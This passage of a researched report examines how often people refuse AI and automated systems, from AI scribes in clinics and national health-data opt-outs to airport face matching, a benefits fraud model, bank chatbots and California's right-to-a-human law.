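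In the NYU study, Lawrence and colleagues recruited 103 NYU Langone patients through Dscout, a commercial research app, and paid each of them $30 for a 60-minute survey. All of them said they had already had a visit that used an AI scribe. The survey asked about those visits and about hypothetical scenarios, including some about consent. Given basic information about the tool, 84 patients (81.6 percent) said they would consent. Given details of its AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3 percent) said they would.

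| | Kaiser Permanente | NYU Langone, brief description | NYU Langone, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | Under 0.5% | 18.4% | 44.7% |
| What the figure records | Refusals at real visits | Survey answers | Survey answers |
| Scale | Rollout of about 2.6 million visits | 103 patients | The same 103 patients |
| Setting | Clinic, with signs or a spoken explanation | Research app | Research app |

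### What could explain the gap

The wording explains part of the drop from 84 patients agreeing to 57. The same people answered both times, so differences between patients can't account for it. But Lawrence and colleagues added several facts at once, and it's impossible to tell which one put people off. The company's role is a good candidate, since 61 of the 103 patients didn't want the scribe's maker to receive their data. Only 19 patients declined the brief version, so at least 42 of those 61 accepted it, though it did not spell out this data sharing. Similarly, at least 15 of the 61 accepted the detailed version, so disclosure did not lead every objector to refuse.

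Some of the drop may come from asking patients twice. A person who says yes, then reads a longer version of the same request, may take the additions as a warning. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that their study is qualitative and cannot identify causes. A cleaner test would give each patient only one version, chosen at random.

Other researchers have cited only the more favourable NYU figure. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, by Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, reports a survey of primary care patients at UC Davis Health in early 2024, before the health system introduced its scribe. Of the 9,171 patients emailed, 1,893 completed the survey. Among them, 48 percent expected the scribe to have a positive effect on the visit, 33 percent were neutral and 19 percent expected a negative effect. The researchers described the scribe as a phone-like tool that listens and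 writes notes for the doctor to review, but did not say where the recording goes. They cited the 81.6 percent of NYU patients who had consented as support for their view that most patients would accept a scribe after appropriate education. They did not mention that consent was 55.3 percent when patients had more information.

Wording cannot explain the whole gap, because 18.4 percent of the NYU patients declined even the brief version, more than 35 times Kaiser's rate. People may refuse more freely in a survey than they would in a clinic, because a patient who says no on a phone screen doesn't have to watch the doctor turn to the keyboard or wonder whether the visit will suffer.

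The NYU sample contains a hint of this. NYU Langone's policy was for clinicians to get spoken consent at the start of each visit, and everyone surveyed reported a visit with a scribe. If clinicians followed the policy, all 103 patients had already agreed to a scribe at least once, including the 19 who declined the brief version and the 46 who declined the detailed one. Some may have changed their minds after trying it, and others may have agreed because a doctor was asking.

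Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, surveyed a much larger group about recent visits. Between May and July 2025, Stanford Health Care included questions about the scribe in its routine email survey, and 2,202 patients replied after visits that had involved one. Asked whether they would like the same provider to use it again, 73.6 percent said yes, 18.9 percent said no and the rest gave no answer. All of them could have declined the first time. The question comes close to the check needed at the two invented hospitals, where researchers would ask people who did not refuse whether they would rather have done so.

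The Stanford result does not prove that a fifth of patients went along unwillingly. Some may have been content at first and then disliked the result, and others may have had a mild preference against the tool rather than an objection. Nearly 60 percent of the respondents were 70 or older, and the researchers had no response rate. They suspected that people who liked technology were more likely to reply, in which case the true share of dissatisfied patients would be higher. Kaiser's own survey of 118 patients after visits with a scribe provides weaker evidence in the same direction. In that survey, 8 percent reported some discomfort, at least 16 times the reported refusal rate.

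Who asks for consent may matter as much as how the request is worded. An internist in the NYU study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" One patient suggested that the front desk ask instead, so that nobody felt pressured into agreeing. Another physician thought the power dynamics in the room made good consent hard to get without a long conversation, which there was no time for. These comments don't measure felt coercion, which patients would have to be asked about directly, but they give a reason to expect fewer refusals when a doctor asks than when an app does.

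Patients can also agree because a doctor asks and still stand by that decision. Some NYU patients said they were willing because they trusted their doctor, and one assumed that the hospital's lawyers and compliance specialists had approved the tool. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026), 19 of 54 patients in an English fracture clinic said a clinician's recommendation would make them more likely to consent, six said it would make them less likely, and 29 said it would make no difference. Patients made these predictions in a waiting room, and XY, the patient in the invented case who gave in to Dr M, might have predicted the same.

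Doctors also influence the refusal rate by choosing whom to ask. Some NYU clinicians used the scribe selectively, relying on a "gut feeling" to spot patients who wouldn't like it. A Toronto doctor told researchers, speaking of very sensitive appointments, "I usually just don't bring it up." The doctor wanted to spare the patient stress and, judging by the context, left the scribe off rather than recording in secret. This is considerate and probably protects people who would have found refusing difficult. But if doctors skip the patients most likely to say no, a clinic could report almost no refusals even though many of its patients would have objected. Kaiser physicians decide for themselves whether to use the scribe. Of those who answered a survey, 63 percent used it at every in-person visit and another 29 percent at most of them, which left room for some selection.

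The makeup of the NYU sample is a bigger worry than its size. With 103 people, chance alone could move the 55.3 percent by about ten points in either direction, so even the high end would be far below 99.5. The participants' average age was 37, over 80 percent had at least a college degree, and all of them used an app where people take part in research for money. Such a group might be unusually relaxed about sharing data, or unusually alert to the risks. The other surveys don't settle how age would affect the result. At UC Davis, 31 percent of patients aged 18 to 30 expected the scribe to have a negative effect, against 18 percent of those over 50, though the younger group had only 64 people. In the fracture clinic, the people most likely to want no AI at all were 60 or older.

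Counts from real clinics mostly support the lower estimates of how many patients refuse. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small pilot in palliative medicine, two resident doctors asked 21 patients for consent and all agreed. Of the 89 UK GPs who routinely asked, 79 estimated that 10 percent of patients or fewer declined, which is compatible with both Kaiser's figure and one 20 times higher. In the fracture clinic, 13 of 54 patients said they would be unlikely to opt in, but the question was hypothetical.

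Very few patients seem to refuse an AI scribe when a clinician asks briefly and in person, but about a fifth say they would rather not have one when researchers ask them elsewhere. Fuller disclosure more than doubled refusals at NYU Langone, but this was tested only on a screen. A clinic could test whether the same happens in practice by giving patients either the short or the full description before an appointment and counting how many in each group decline.

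### What patients leave unsaid

Some patients accept the scribe but then say less. Of the 103 NYU patients, 65 said a scribe would not change their behaviour during a routine physical examination. But 35.0 percent said they would be more likely to censor themselves on mental health, 40.8 percent on sexual health and 51.5 percent on illicit activity. More than three-quarters wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. One patient, who mentioned the political climate and women's health, was terrified that someone could gather the information and use it against her.

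These are people's predictions about themselves, and the Toronto interviews support them only indirectly. Seven of the 17 doctors suspected that the scribe affected what patients disclosed. One described a patient who agreed to it but later, in a vulnerable moment, asked the doctor to turn it off. Another patient didn't want a sensitive matter recorded even though the doctor promised to delete it. The doctor thought the patient did not want "somebody else to formulate an opinion or note on him." In the fracture clinic survey, 16 of 54 patients thought they would be less open about their concerns, and 24 disagreed.

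By contrast, a Toronto doctor reported that patients with mental health problems felt more heard because the doctor no longer typed while they talked. AI note-takers may well help some patients open up and silence others, but a refusal rate doesn't measure either effect. It would count XY as a success for accepting the AI note-taker, even though XY then asked nothing about cannabis or mushrooms.

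Lawrence and colleagues recommend a two-step opt-in, in which patients get information before the visit and confirm their choice just before it begins. They also suggest letting patients accept an AI scribe for routine visits but refuse one for, say, mental health assessments, and keeping this consent separate from the general treatment form. Clinicians in their study disagreed about when to ask. Some wanted to do it just before turning on the scribe, because anything else felt sneaky, while others wanted check-in staff to do it.

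### Lawsuits over recording

Patients have begun to sue over AI scribes. Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026) reported in June on a suit alleging that clinicians at Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, recorded patients without asking them first. The article also cited an investigation by Medscape, a medical news site, as evidence of widespread consent failures.

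*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, November 2026) describes a later federal suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The lead plaintiff, whose two children received care there, including mental health services, says nobody mentioned the AI scribe. The suit also alleges that recordings went to servers run by Abridge, the scribe's maker, and that Abridge used them to improve its products. Some parents allegedly agreed to a recording without learning about the AI training. The plaintiffs want damages and an order to stop the hospital using the tool. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

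The Dayton complaint is about where the recording goes and what a company does with it, the same facts that separated the two NYU descriptions. If a court accepted the argument, a hospital could have signed consent for every recording and still lose, because the form left out the information patients cared about. Accounts of the Dayton programme's scale also differ. The suit alleges that the hospital had adopted Abridge in all its clinics by May 2025, while a local television station reported at about that time that 25 percent of the hospital's providers used it.

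Other plaintiffs rely on laws against secret recording. In *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, O'Brien (2026) reported in November on a class action whose plaintiffs argue that healthcare providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. That law generally requires everyone in a private conversation to consent to being recorded, so a sign in the waiting room may be a weak defence if a patient never saw it.

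A Washington state judge held that exam-room recordings serve administrative purposes, much like a doctor's handwritten notes, and that patients have no right to them, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The AMA called it one of the first such rulings in the country. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a patient's legal fight for the recording of a telehealth visit as a possible sign of more litigation. If other courts follow the Washington judge, patients who dispute a note, or its record of their consent, may have little evidence to challenge the clinician's written account.

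## Government services: how many people refuse face scans and shared records

Refusals of AI scribes are hard to count because they happen in conversation and clinicians may never note them. Governments sometimes keep better records. England and Australia each run a national scheme for sharing health data, let people opt out, and publish how many do. Each scheme sets a default for tens of millions of people in an essential service, although neither is an AI system that handles people's cases. US airports use AI to match travellers' faces to their ID, but there is much less evidence on how many travellers refuse.

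### England's national data opt-out

The National Health Service (NHS) uses patients' records for research and planning as well as treatment. Since May 2018, patients in England have been able to stop most of the research and planning use through the national data opt-out. The opt-out followed the failure of Care.data, an earlier plan for a national database that the public did not trust (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024, *NHS national data opt-outs*).

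Patients can opt out with a few taps under "Your Health" in the NHS App, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* page. They can also do it online, by phone, by email or by post. The choice is linked to the patient's NHS number and stays in force, even after death, unless the patient changes it. Where the policy applies, organisations must check whether patients have opted out before using their data. Patients must opt out separately to keep their details out of the national register of cancers, rare diseases and congenital anomalies.

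In May 2021 the government launched a plan to copy GP records from across England into one database, with coded identifiers in place of names. Campaigners said the plan lacked openness and urged people to opt out before a June deadline. In late May, 2.77 percent of patients had opted out. Over the next month the register gained 1,339,862 opt-outs, raising the share to 4.97 percent. It climbed to 5.39 percent by the start of November and then barely moved for three years. The latest figure, from Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, is 5.62 percent on 31 May 2026.

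| Date | Share opted out | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% | Tazare and colleagues |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% | Tazare and colleagues |
| 1 November 2021 | 5.39% | Tazare and colleagues |
| November 2024 | 5.40% | NHS England |
| 31 May 2026 | 5.62% | Understanding Patient Data |

The percentages are safer to compare than the raw counts. NHS England gave the November 2024 total as 3,619,104 opt-outs, which would be 5.40 percent of about 67 million patients. Only 61 million people were registered with a GP in England in 2021. The difference may arise because the opt-out total includes people who have died, since their opt-outs stay on the system.

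Patients could opt out both before and after June 2021, so a change in how hard it was to refuse is unlikely to explain the jump. Tazare and colleagues attribute it to the campaigns and the concerns behind them, though they did not test how these led people to opt out. By the end of that June, the opt-out rate was highest among people in their thirties, at 6.37 percent, and was 1.38 percent among children under ten. Women opted out more often than men (5.53 versus 4.41 percent). Local rates ranged from 2.31 percent in Doncaster to 11.35 percent in Oldham, with no clear link to deprivation. The researchers could not study in more detail who refuses and why, because opting out also removes a patient's records from research.

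Many patients are wrong about whether they have opted out. In the Understanding Patient Data poll, 27 percent of respondents thought they had, nearly five times the official rate. Some may have used a separate opt-out at their GP practice, which the government does not count centrally, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*. That is unlikely to explain a 21-point gap. In the same poll, 36 percent did not know they could opt out and 21 percent were unsure, so at most 43 percent knew.

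A planned awareness campaign may show how wider awareness affects the opt-out rate. According to *GPDOO numbers* (2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, UK Biobank and other research bodies expect the campaign to lower the rate, while medConfidential thinks it could rise towards the share of people who believe they have already opted out. The 2021 experience favours medConfidential's view, but much of the publicity that year came from opponents of the scheme.

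The research bodies have reason to worry about the opt-out rate. Tazare and colleagues imagined a study of 10 million adults with an 80 percent chance of detecting a small rise in a rare cancer. If 5 percent of them opted out at random, the chance would fall to 78 percent, and if 20 percent did, it would fall to 71 percent. Opt-outs that are not random could do more harm. If people with anxiety and people with the cancer were both unusually likely to refuse, the remaining records could show a link between the two conditions that does not exist. medConfidential replies that researchers would have complained loudly if opt-outs had damaged their work with pandemic data, and that no such complaints came. But this kind of bias would be hard to spot, because detecting it would require the missing records.

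### The Federated Data Platform

In November 2023 NHS England awarded the contract for its Federated Data Platform to a group led by Palantir, a US data company with military customers. The platform connects data that hospitals and other NHS bodies hold in separate systems, for uses such as scheduling operations. The government must decide by December 2026 whether to extend the contract, and two parliamentary committees have recommended against an extension, according to a briefing for members of Parliament, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026).

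James Frith, the minister for health innovation, told a committee in an August 2026 letter that mistrust of Palantir could make people less willing to share data with the NHS. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, opt-outs rose by about 20,000 when NHS England announced the Palantir platform in 2023, and by about 60,000 in the four months before Frith wrote. Frith attributed the recent rise, which is about 0.1 percent of England's population, to more media interest rather than to anything the programme had done.

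The letter also compares this rise with 2021, when Frith says opt-outs went from below 1 percent to above 5 percent. In the official data that Tazare and colleagues analysed, the rate was already 2.77 percent in May 2021, so it nearly doubled during that scare rather than rising fivefold. The recent rise may also have begun before the four months Frith describes. Between November 2024 and May 2026 the rate rose by 0.22 percentage points, or more than 130,000 people, and less than six weeks of that period falls within those four months.

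People who opt out because of Palantir do not keep their data off Palantir's platform. The national data opt-out does not currently apply there because none of the platform's products has a purpose that requires it, according to a health minister's written answer to Parliament (Ahmed, 2026, in *NHS*). In November 2023 NHS England's website changed its answer on whether patients could opt out of sharing data with the platform. The old answer began with "No", and the new one promised that the national opt-out "will always be respected". The government told Parliament that it had refined the page after feedback (Markham, 2023, in *NHS England*). Both answers can be accurate, since an organisation can respect an opt-out that never applies, but a worried patient would probably take the second as a yes.

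By the end of September 2026, 44,000 people had also filed objections to the platform under data-protection law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Palantir NHS data platform*. NHS England said it would respond. These objections let people specify what they want to stop, which the national opt-out does not.

Similar disputes have begun over AI. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, accuses a flagship research project, which trained an AI model on patient records, of working around patients' choices. The opt-out figures do not show whether this allegation is true or how many of the recent refusals had anything to do with AI.

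### Australia's My Health Record

My Health Record is an online summary of a person's key health information, which doctors, hospitals and pharmacists can read and add to. At first Australians had to sign up for one. In early 2018 more than one in five had a record, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *My Health Record*, a sponsored article. From July that year the government switched to an opt-out system, under which everyone in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, would get a record unless they refused by a deadline. People could refuse online or by phone, and those in regional and remote areas, including Indigenous communities, could also use paper forms.

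In the end 2,517,921 people opted out, according to SBS's *My Health opt-outs jump to 2.5 million*. iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record* puts the eligible population at 25,459,544, so 9.9 percent opted out. Participation therefore rose from about a fifth of Australians to nine-tenths in roughly a year. Just under 70 percent had no record before the switch to opt-out and did not refuse one, so they received one by default.

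A change of nearly 70 points is far above the average of 27 that Jachimowicz and colleagues found across published studies. Participants in those studies saw the choice, whereas many Australians may never have thought about a health record under the old system, and many may not have heard that they were getting one under the new system.

SBS reported that an early surge in refusals was followed by what the head of the Australian Digital Health Agency described as a significant drop-off. By the end of October 2018, 1.147 million people had opted out. The government then extended the deadline to 31 January 2019 under pressure over privacy, and about 1.4 million more people opted out. The opt-out share was about 4.5 percent at the end of October and more than doubled during the extra three months.

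The government aimed to keep opt-outs below 10 percent, and a senior health official told a Senate hearing that the rate had ended up at about that level. Such a target is awkward because the government is also responsible for telling people how to opt out.

About 300,000 Australians cancelled a record within roughly four weeks of the opt-out deadline, according to GovTech Review's *The ins and outs of My Health Record*. SBS's *MyHealth opt-in and opt-out rates level* reports that nearly as many people were later opting back in as opting out. By July 2026, 546,000 people had registered for a record after once refusing or cancelling one, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *My Health Record* (2026). They made up at most about a fifth of everyone who had refused or cancelled.

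Enrolment was a poor guide to use. The system now has more than 25 million records and 2.4 billion documents, but healthcare providers uploaded nearly all of the documents. Members of the public have uploaded about 646,000, fewer than three for every 100 records. Doctors seem to have been slow to use the system too. *My Health Record use surges as Agency improves access for clinicians* (Australian Digital Health Agency, 2026) reports that clinicians' views of imaging reports rose by 866 percent between May 2023 and August 2026, and views of pathology reports by 642 percent. To leave room for that much growth, clinicians must have opened few such reports in 2023, four years after nearly everyone got a record. The growth followed the announcement of Share by Default, a policy that makes uploading test results the norm for providers and helped add useful content to the records that default enrolment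 had created.

### What data opt-outs can teach about AI

An English patient opts out of data sharing once, in private, and still gets the same care from the same people, but a patient who declines an AI scribe may have to do it at each visit, in front of the doctor. This may be one reason why 5 to 10 percent of people refused these data schemes while fewer than 0.5 percent refused the scribe at Kaiser. The people refusing also had different objections, so the comparison can't show how much privacy alone matters.

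Refusing AI can also be less convenient than accepting it. Someone who refuses an automated phone system may have to wait for a person, and a patient who refuses the use of AI in a diagnosis may wait longer for a result. Fewer people would probably refuse under those conditions, even if just as many objected. The English and Australian rates therefore don't predict how many people would refuse AI.

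The timing of refusals is a better guide. In both countries, large numbers of people refused when a scheme drew bad publicity, though the steps for refusing stayed much the same. An organisation that sees few refusals of its AI during a quiet year has therefore learned little about how many people would refuse after a data breach or a scandal, or if a company its users distrust took over the contract. England's register can show a rise in refusals within weeks, but few hospitals or agencies that run AI by default have anything like it.

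### Face matching at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, uses face matching at hundreds of airports. At a standard checkpoint, a camera takes a traveller's photo and software compares it with the photo on their ID (one-to-one matching). Some lanes for pre-approved travellers use one-to-many matching, in which the software looks for the face in a set of stored photos. These checks are separate from the border checks described earlier, which non-citizens can't refuse.

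At a TSA checkpoint, a traveller who doesn't want the face scan has to tell the officer, who then compares their face with their ID by eye. The TSA says travellers are free to decline, but Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) notes that doing so can be complicated. A manual check should be easy to provide, since the officer is already there, so the main weakness seems to be in telling travellers they can ask for one.

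The fullest traveller evidence comes from the Algorithmic Justice League, a US campaign group founded by Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for research on bias in face recognition. For its report *Comply to Fly?*, the group collected 420 scorecards from domestic travellers about their experiences at checkpoints in 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology*, 99 percent received no verbal notice of their right to opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign. Marketplace quotes Buolamwini as saying that 74 percent did not know they could refuse.

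Of the travellers who refused, 67 percent reported treatment such as verbal abuse, public shaming and perceived extra scrutiny. That figure is probably too high for travellers in general, because the group recruited through a campaign against the technology, and people who had been shouted at had more reason to send in a scorecard than people who had been waved through. The group received fewer than five scorecards per airport on average, too few to show whether this treatment was limited to a few checkpoints or happened at many.

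The figures on notice are more persuasive, because the likely bias is in the opposite direction. People who follow a campaign about face scans should know more about their rights than other passengers, so if most of them were unaware, the share among all travellers may be even higher. The Oxford institute also says the findings agree with those of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency whose staff reported on the TSA's face matching in May 2025.

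None of this gives a refusal rate. The scorecards can't be used to estimate one, because the group told travellers about the opt-out and invited them to report on it. An official count would require officers to log each refusal. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret if the awareness figure is right. Suppose 30 percent of travellers would rather not have the scan, but only 26 percent of those know they can refuse. Then at most 8 percent would opt out, even if everyone who knew felt free to refuse.

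### Scores that nobody can refuse

Governments also use software to choose which claims and tax returns to check more closely, and people usually cannot opt out. The US Internal Revenue Service, for instance, has long scored tax returns to help choose which to audit. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published an unusually detailed account of a newer system.

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants who can't manage until their first payment can ask for an advance of up to the full amount. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025, totalling £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a machine-learning model that scores requests for fraud risk before payment. The model scores about one million people a year, according to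 *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

According to the DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), high-risk requests go to an employee, mixed with a control group of other requests. The employee decides whether to pay without seeing a score or knowing that the model picked the case. For requests that the model flagged and the employee approved, the median payment came one day later than for requests approved automatically. The DWP estimates that the model is about three times better at finding fraud than random selection.

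The department gives claimants general notice in its privacy policy that it may use AI on their data to prevent fraud, and a human makes the decision about anyone the model flags. But the assessment describes no way for a claimant to refuse the scoring. The department considered only two alternatives, doing nothing or demanding evidence from every claimant, and it rejected the second as inefficient and a burden on honest people.

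A simple opt-out would defeat the model's purpose, because fraudsters would be the most likely to use it. The DWP could in principle refer anyone who opted out to an employee instead. At present that would typically delay an honest claimant by a day, which matters to someone who has asked for an advance because they can't pay a bill. If many people opted out, everyone referred would wait longer. Employees might also come to treat opting out as suspicious, unless the department hid the reason for the referral, as it already does when the model refers someone.

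The model scores everyone, but the burden falls unevenly. It was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, though employees rejected the flagged requests at an equivalent rate in both groups. If, to use invented numbers, the model flagged 100 of 1,000 UK nationals and 200 of 1,000 non-UK nationals, and employees rejected half of the flagged requests in each group, its flags would be equally accurate for both. But 100 honest non-UK nationals would wait longer for their money, compared with 50 honest UK nationals. Some age groups fared worse, because the model flagged them more often and was wrong about them more often.

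The DWP concluded that the risk of unfair treatment was minimal and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, but decided to retrain it to reduce the disparities. The department could check for disparities by age but not, for example, by ethnicity or disability, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Big Brother Watch, which obtained internal documents on the model, calls it "riddled with algorithmic bias" and says the department went to court to keep some details secret. Claimants whom the model wrongly flags can contest the result only afterwards, and laws on automated decisions may not help them much when an employee made the final decision.

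## Banking and customer service: getting past the chatbot to a person

Benefit claimants in Britain cannot refuse the fraud model and may never notice it. A bank's chatbot is easier to notice, and a customer can opt out of it by asking for a person. Reaching an employee who can deal with the problem takes time and persistence. The bank decides how hard that is, and it usually saves money when a customer makes do with the chatbot.

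### How the automated front line works

A customer who calls or opens a chat window first reaches software that tries to work out what they want and then directs them to an automated answer, a self-service task such as checking a balance, or a team of staff. Chatbots differ in how well they can do this, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis for state legislators. The simplest offer buttons that lead down a fixed tree of choices. Others search a message for keywords and return a stored answer. The newest use generative AI, so they can follow ordinary conversation and ask clarifying questions by text or voice.

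Escalation rules determine when the chatbot transfers a customer to staff. A bank might require a transfer when the customer asks for one, when the chatbot has twice failed to understand, or when the subject is fraud or a death in the family. The customer then usually joins a queue and may have to explain everything again.

Containment is the share of contacts that never reach staff. It is easy to count and roughly tracks the money saved, so managers may set targets for it. But it counts people who gave up as well as people who got help.

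Suppose 1,000 customers contact a bank in a week and 700 never reach staff, a containment rate of 70 percent. The chatbot helped 500 of the 700, and the other 200 gave up. If the bank then removes the "speak to an agent" button from the first screen and 50 more customers give up, containment rises to 75 percent, although the chatbot still helps only 500 people. A confident wrong answer can also raise the rate, because the customer leaves without asking for a person. To find out how many problems the chatbot solved, the bank would have to check whether customers came back about the same thing.

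Customers trying to reach a person can get stuck at several points. The software may not recognise the request, or may respond with another question and start the conversation over, a loop that the Assembly committee calls "chatbot purgatory". Customers who don't speak the main language can have more trouble. The committee cites an estimate that only 29 percent of businesses have successfully deployed multilingual chatbots. Customers who get through may still wait a long time, lose the connection, or reach an employee who lacks the authority to fix the problem. A bank customer who is disputing a payment or locked out of an account may be unable to pay the rent until a person steps in.

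### What customers say about chatbots

A bank's logs would be the best evidence of how often customers ask for a person and fail to get one, while surveys are a rougher guide. In a 2024 Ipsos white paper cited by the Assembly committee, 35 percent of respondents said chatbots solved their problems effectively, 85 percent said they usually needed a human, and 88 percent preferred to talk to one. Those answers concern customer service in general, and many respondents probably had older, scripted chatbots in mind.

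Among bank customers, 29 percent were satisfied with chatbot support, compared with 60 percent for mobile apps and 57 percent for cash machines, according to PYMNTS's *72% of Consumers Say Personalization Shapes Where They Bank*. Apps and cash machines also replace bank staff, so customers evidently don't object to all automation. They may rate chatbots lower because they turn to customer service when something has already gone wrong. The same article reports that 64 percent preferred companies to avoid AI in customer service if it blocks access to a human. This figure doesn't show how many would object to a chatbot that let them reach a person easily.

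Some customers may prefer a chatbot. *Earning Trust with Every Interaction* (2025), by the US nonprofit Commonwealth, draws on a survey of 3,000 chatbot users and two field tests with a credit union's chatbot. It distinguishes five kinds of trust, including trust that a provider will help without judging the customer. A person who has fallen behind on a loan might find it easier to trust software than an employee not to judge them. But the survey leaves out people who refuse to use chatbots.

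The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a larger survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). The research organisation NORC questioned a nationally representative sample of 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. The survey asked, "As far as you know, have you personally encountered AI" in any of a list of situations with a financial company, which could be an insurer, lender or investment firm as well as a bank. For each situation, it then asked those who said they had encountered AI how they felt about the experience.

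| Where people had encountered AI | Share of all adults | Positive | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service chatbot | 46% | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Personal shopping and product offers | 24% | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| Fraud alerts | 22% | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Automated credit decision | 16% | 37% | 34% | 29% |

Chatbots were the most common encounter and the only one of the seven types listed that drew more negative than positive answers. No type had a negative majority, so the figures don't support the report's closing claim that most people who knowingly encountered AI had negative experiences. Fraud alerts probably did well because they protect customers without making it harder to reach an employee.

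In the same survey, 42 percent of respondents chose better customer service when asked to pick up to three priorities for improving financial services, but only 18 percent called it one of AI's biggest benefits. Thirty-five percent said they would be at least somewhat comfortable with a chatbot that could access their account and fix a billing issue.

Consumer Reports asked whether people should be able to refuse "decision-making that uses AI on major financial matters", giving loan approvals and insurance pricing as examples. Seventy-seven percent said yes, 7 percent said no and 15 percent were unsure. The question was not about chatbots. It also did not mention any drawback to refusing, such as a slower decision, so the answers show support for the right but don't predict how many people would use it. Another question asked what would increase people's trust in a financial company's use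 of AI. Fifty-three percent chose an opt-out from AI-based decisions, slightly more than chose independent audits, and 18 percent said nothing would.

*Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, a Consumer Reports policy paper based on the survey, cites the 77 percent figure to argue for a universal right to opt out of high-stakes financial decisions made by AI. Rights over decisions such as loan refusals come from different laws than the right to reach a person in customer service.

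### A bank that cut its phone staff too soon

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's biggest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It said that an AI voice bot it had introduced to handle simple requests had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. But the union's members said that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

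The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and within weeks the bank reversed the cuts. It admitted it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the jobs, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The bank apologised and let the affected staff keep their roles, move to another position or leave, as People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports.

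Both accounts of the calls could be true. The bot may have taken 2,000 calls a week while total demand grew by more than that, or customers it failed to help may have called again. The pressure on the bank came from its staff, so the case doesn't show that customers disliked the bot. It does show how a bank can make human help harder to get without changing the chatbot's settings. If the cuts had gone ahead while calls were rising, customers could have asked for a person as easily as before but waited longer to reach one.

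### California's right to a person

The consumer advocate Elliott writes in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026) that US states are passing laws to guarantee that customers can reach a person, and criticises the federal government for leaving some people stuck with chatbots. California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) became law on 28 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

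The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide, whether or not they use a chatbot. They must give customers in California a simple way to ask for a human agent on every platform where they provide customer service. Once a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. After that, it must try not to keep them waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. Businesses also may not pass off a chatbot as human.

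The duties apply only during regular business hours, and the 15-minute requirement does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. A business meets the good-faith test if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to comply, so a 40-minute wait is not necessarily a violation. If a customer's card stops working on a Friday afternoon, the bank could comply by offering an appointment on Monday. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

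AB 1609 exempts hospitals in nearly all their dealings with patients, including appointments and billing. It also exempts credit bureaus, lines reserved for other businesses, and telephone and water services that comply with the state regulator's rules. It does not cover government agencies, which are not private businesses, or job applicants, who are not customers. Banks have no exemption, so banking is the essential service the law covers most clearly.

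The law's definition covers only services that customers pay for and excludes those that have a free option with a paid upgrade, so a bank might argue that a fee-free account doesn't qualify. Prosecutors could reply that customers pay in other ways, such as overdraft charges. No court has yet had a chance to decide.

### From five minutes to an appointment

Businesses fought the bill from the start, and legislators weakened it several times. The versions compare as follows.

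| | March 2026 | April 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or a later appointment if the customer prefers | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Duty | Firm requirement | Good-faith effort | Good-faith effort |
| Limit on total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, for repeated failures | $10,000 | $5,000, then $10,000 |

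The change to appointments is important. The April text would have let the customer choose between waiting and booking a later time. The final text appears to leave that choice to the business, which could offer appointments whenever its lines were busy.

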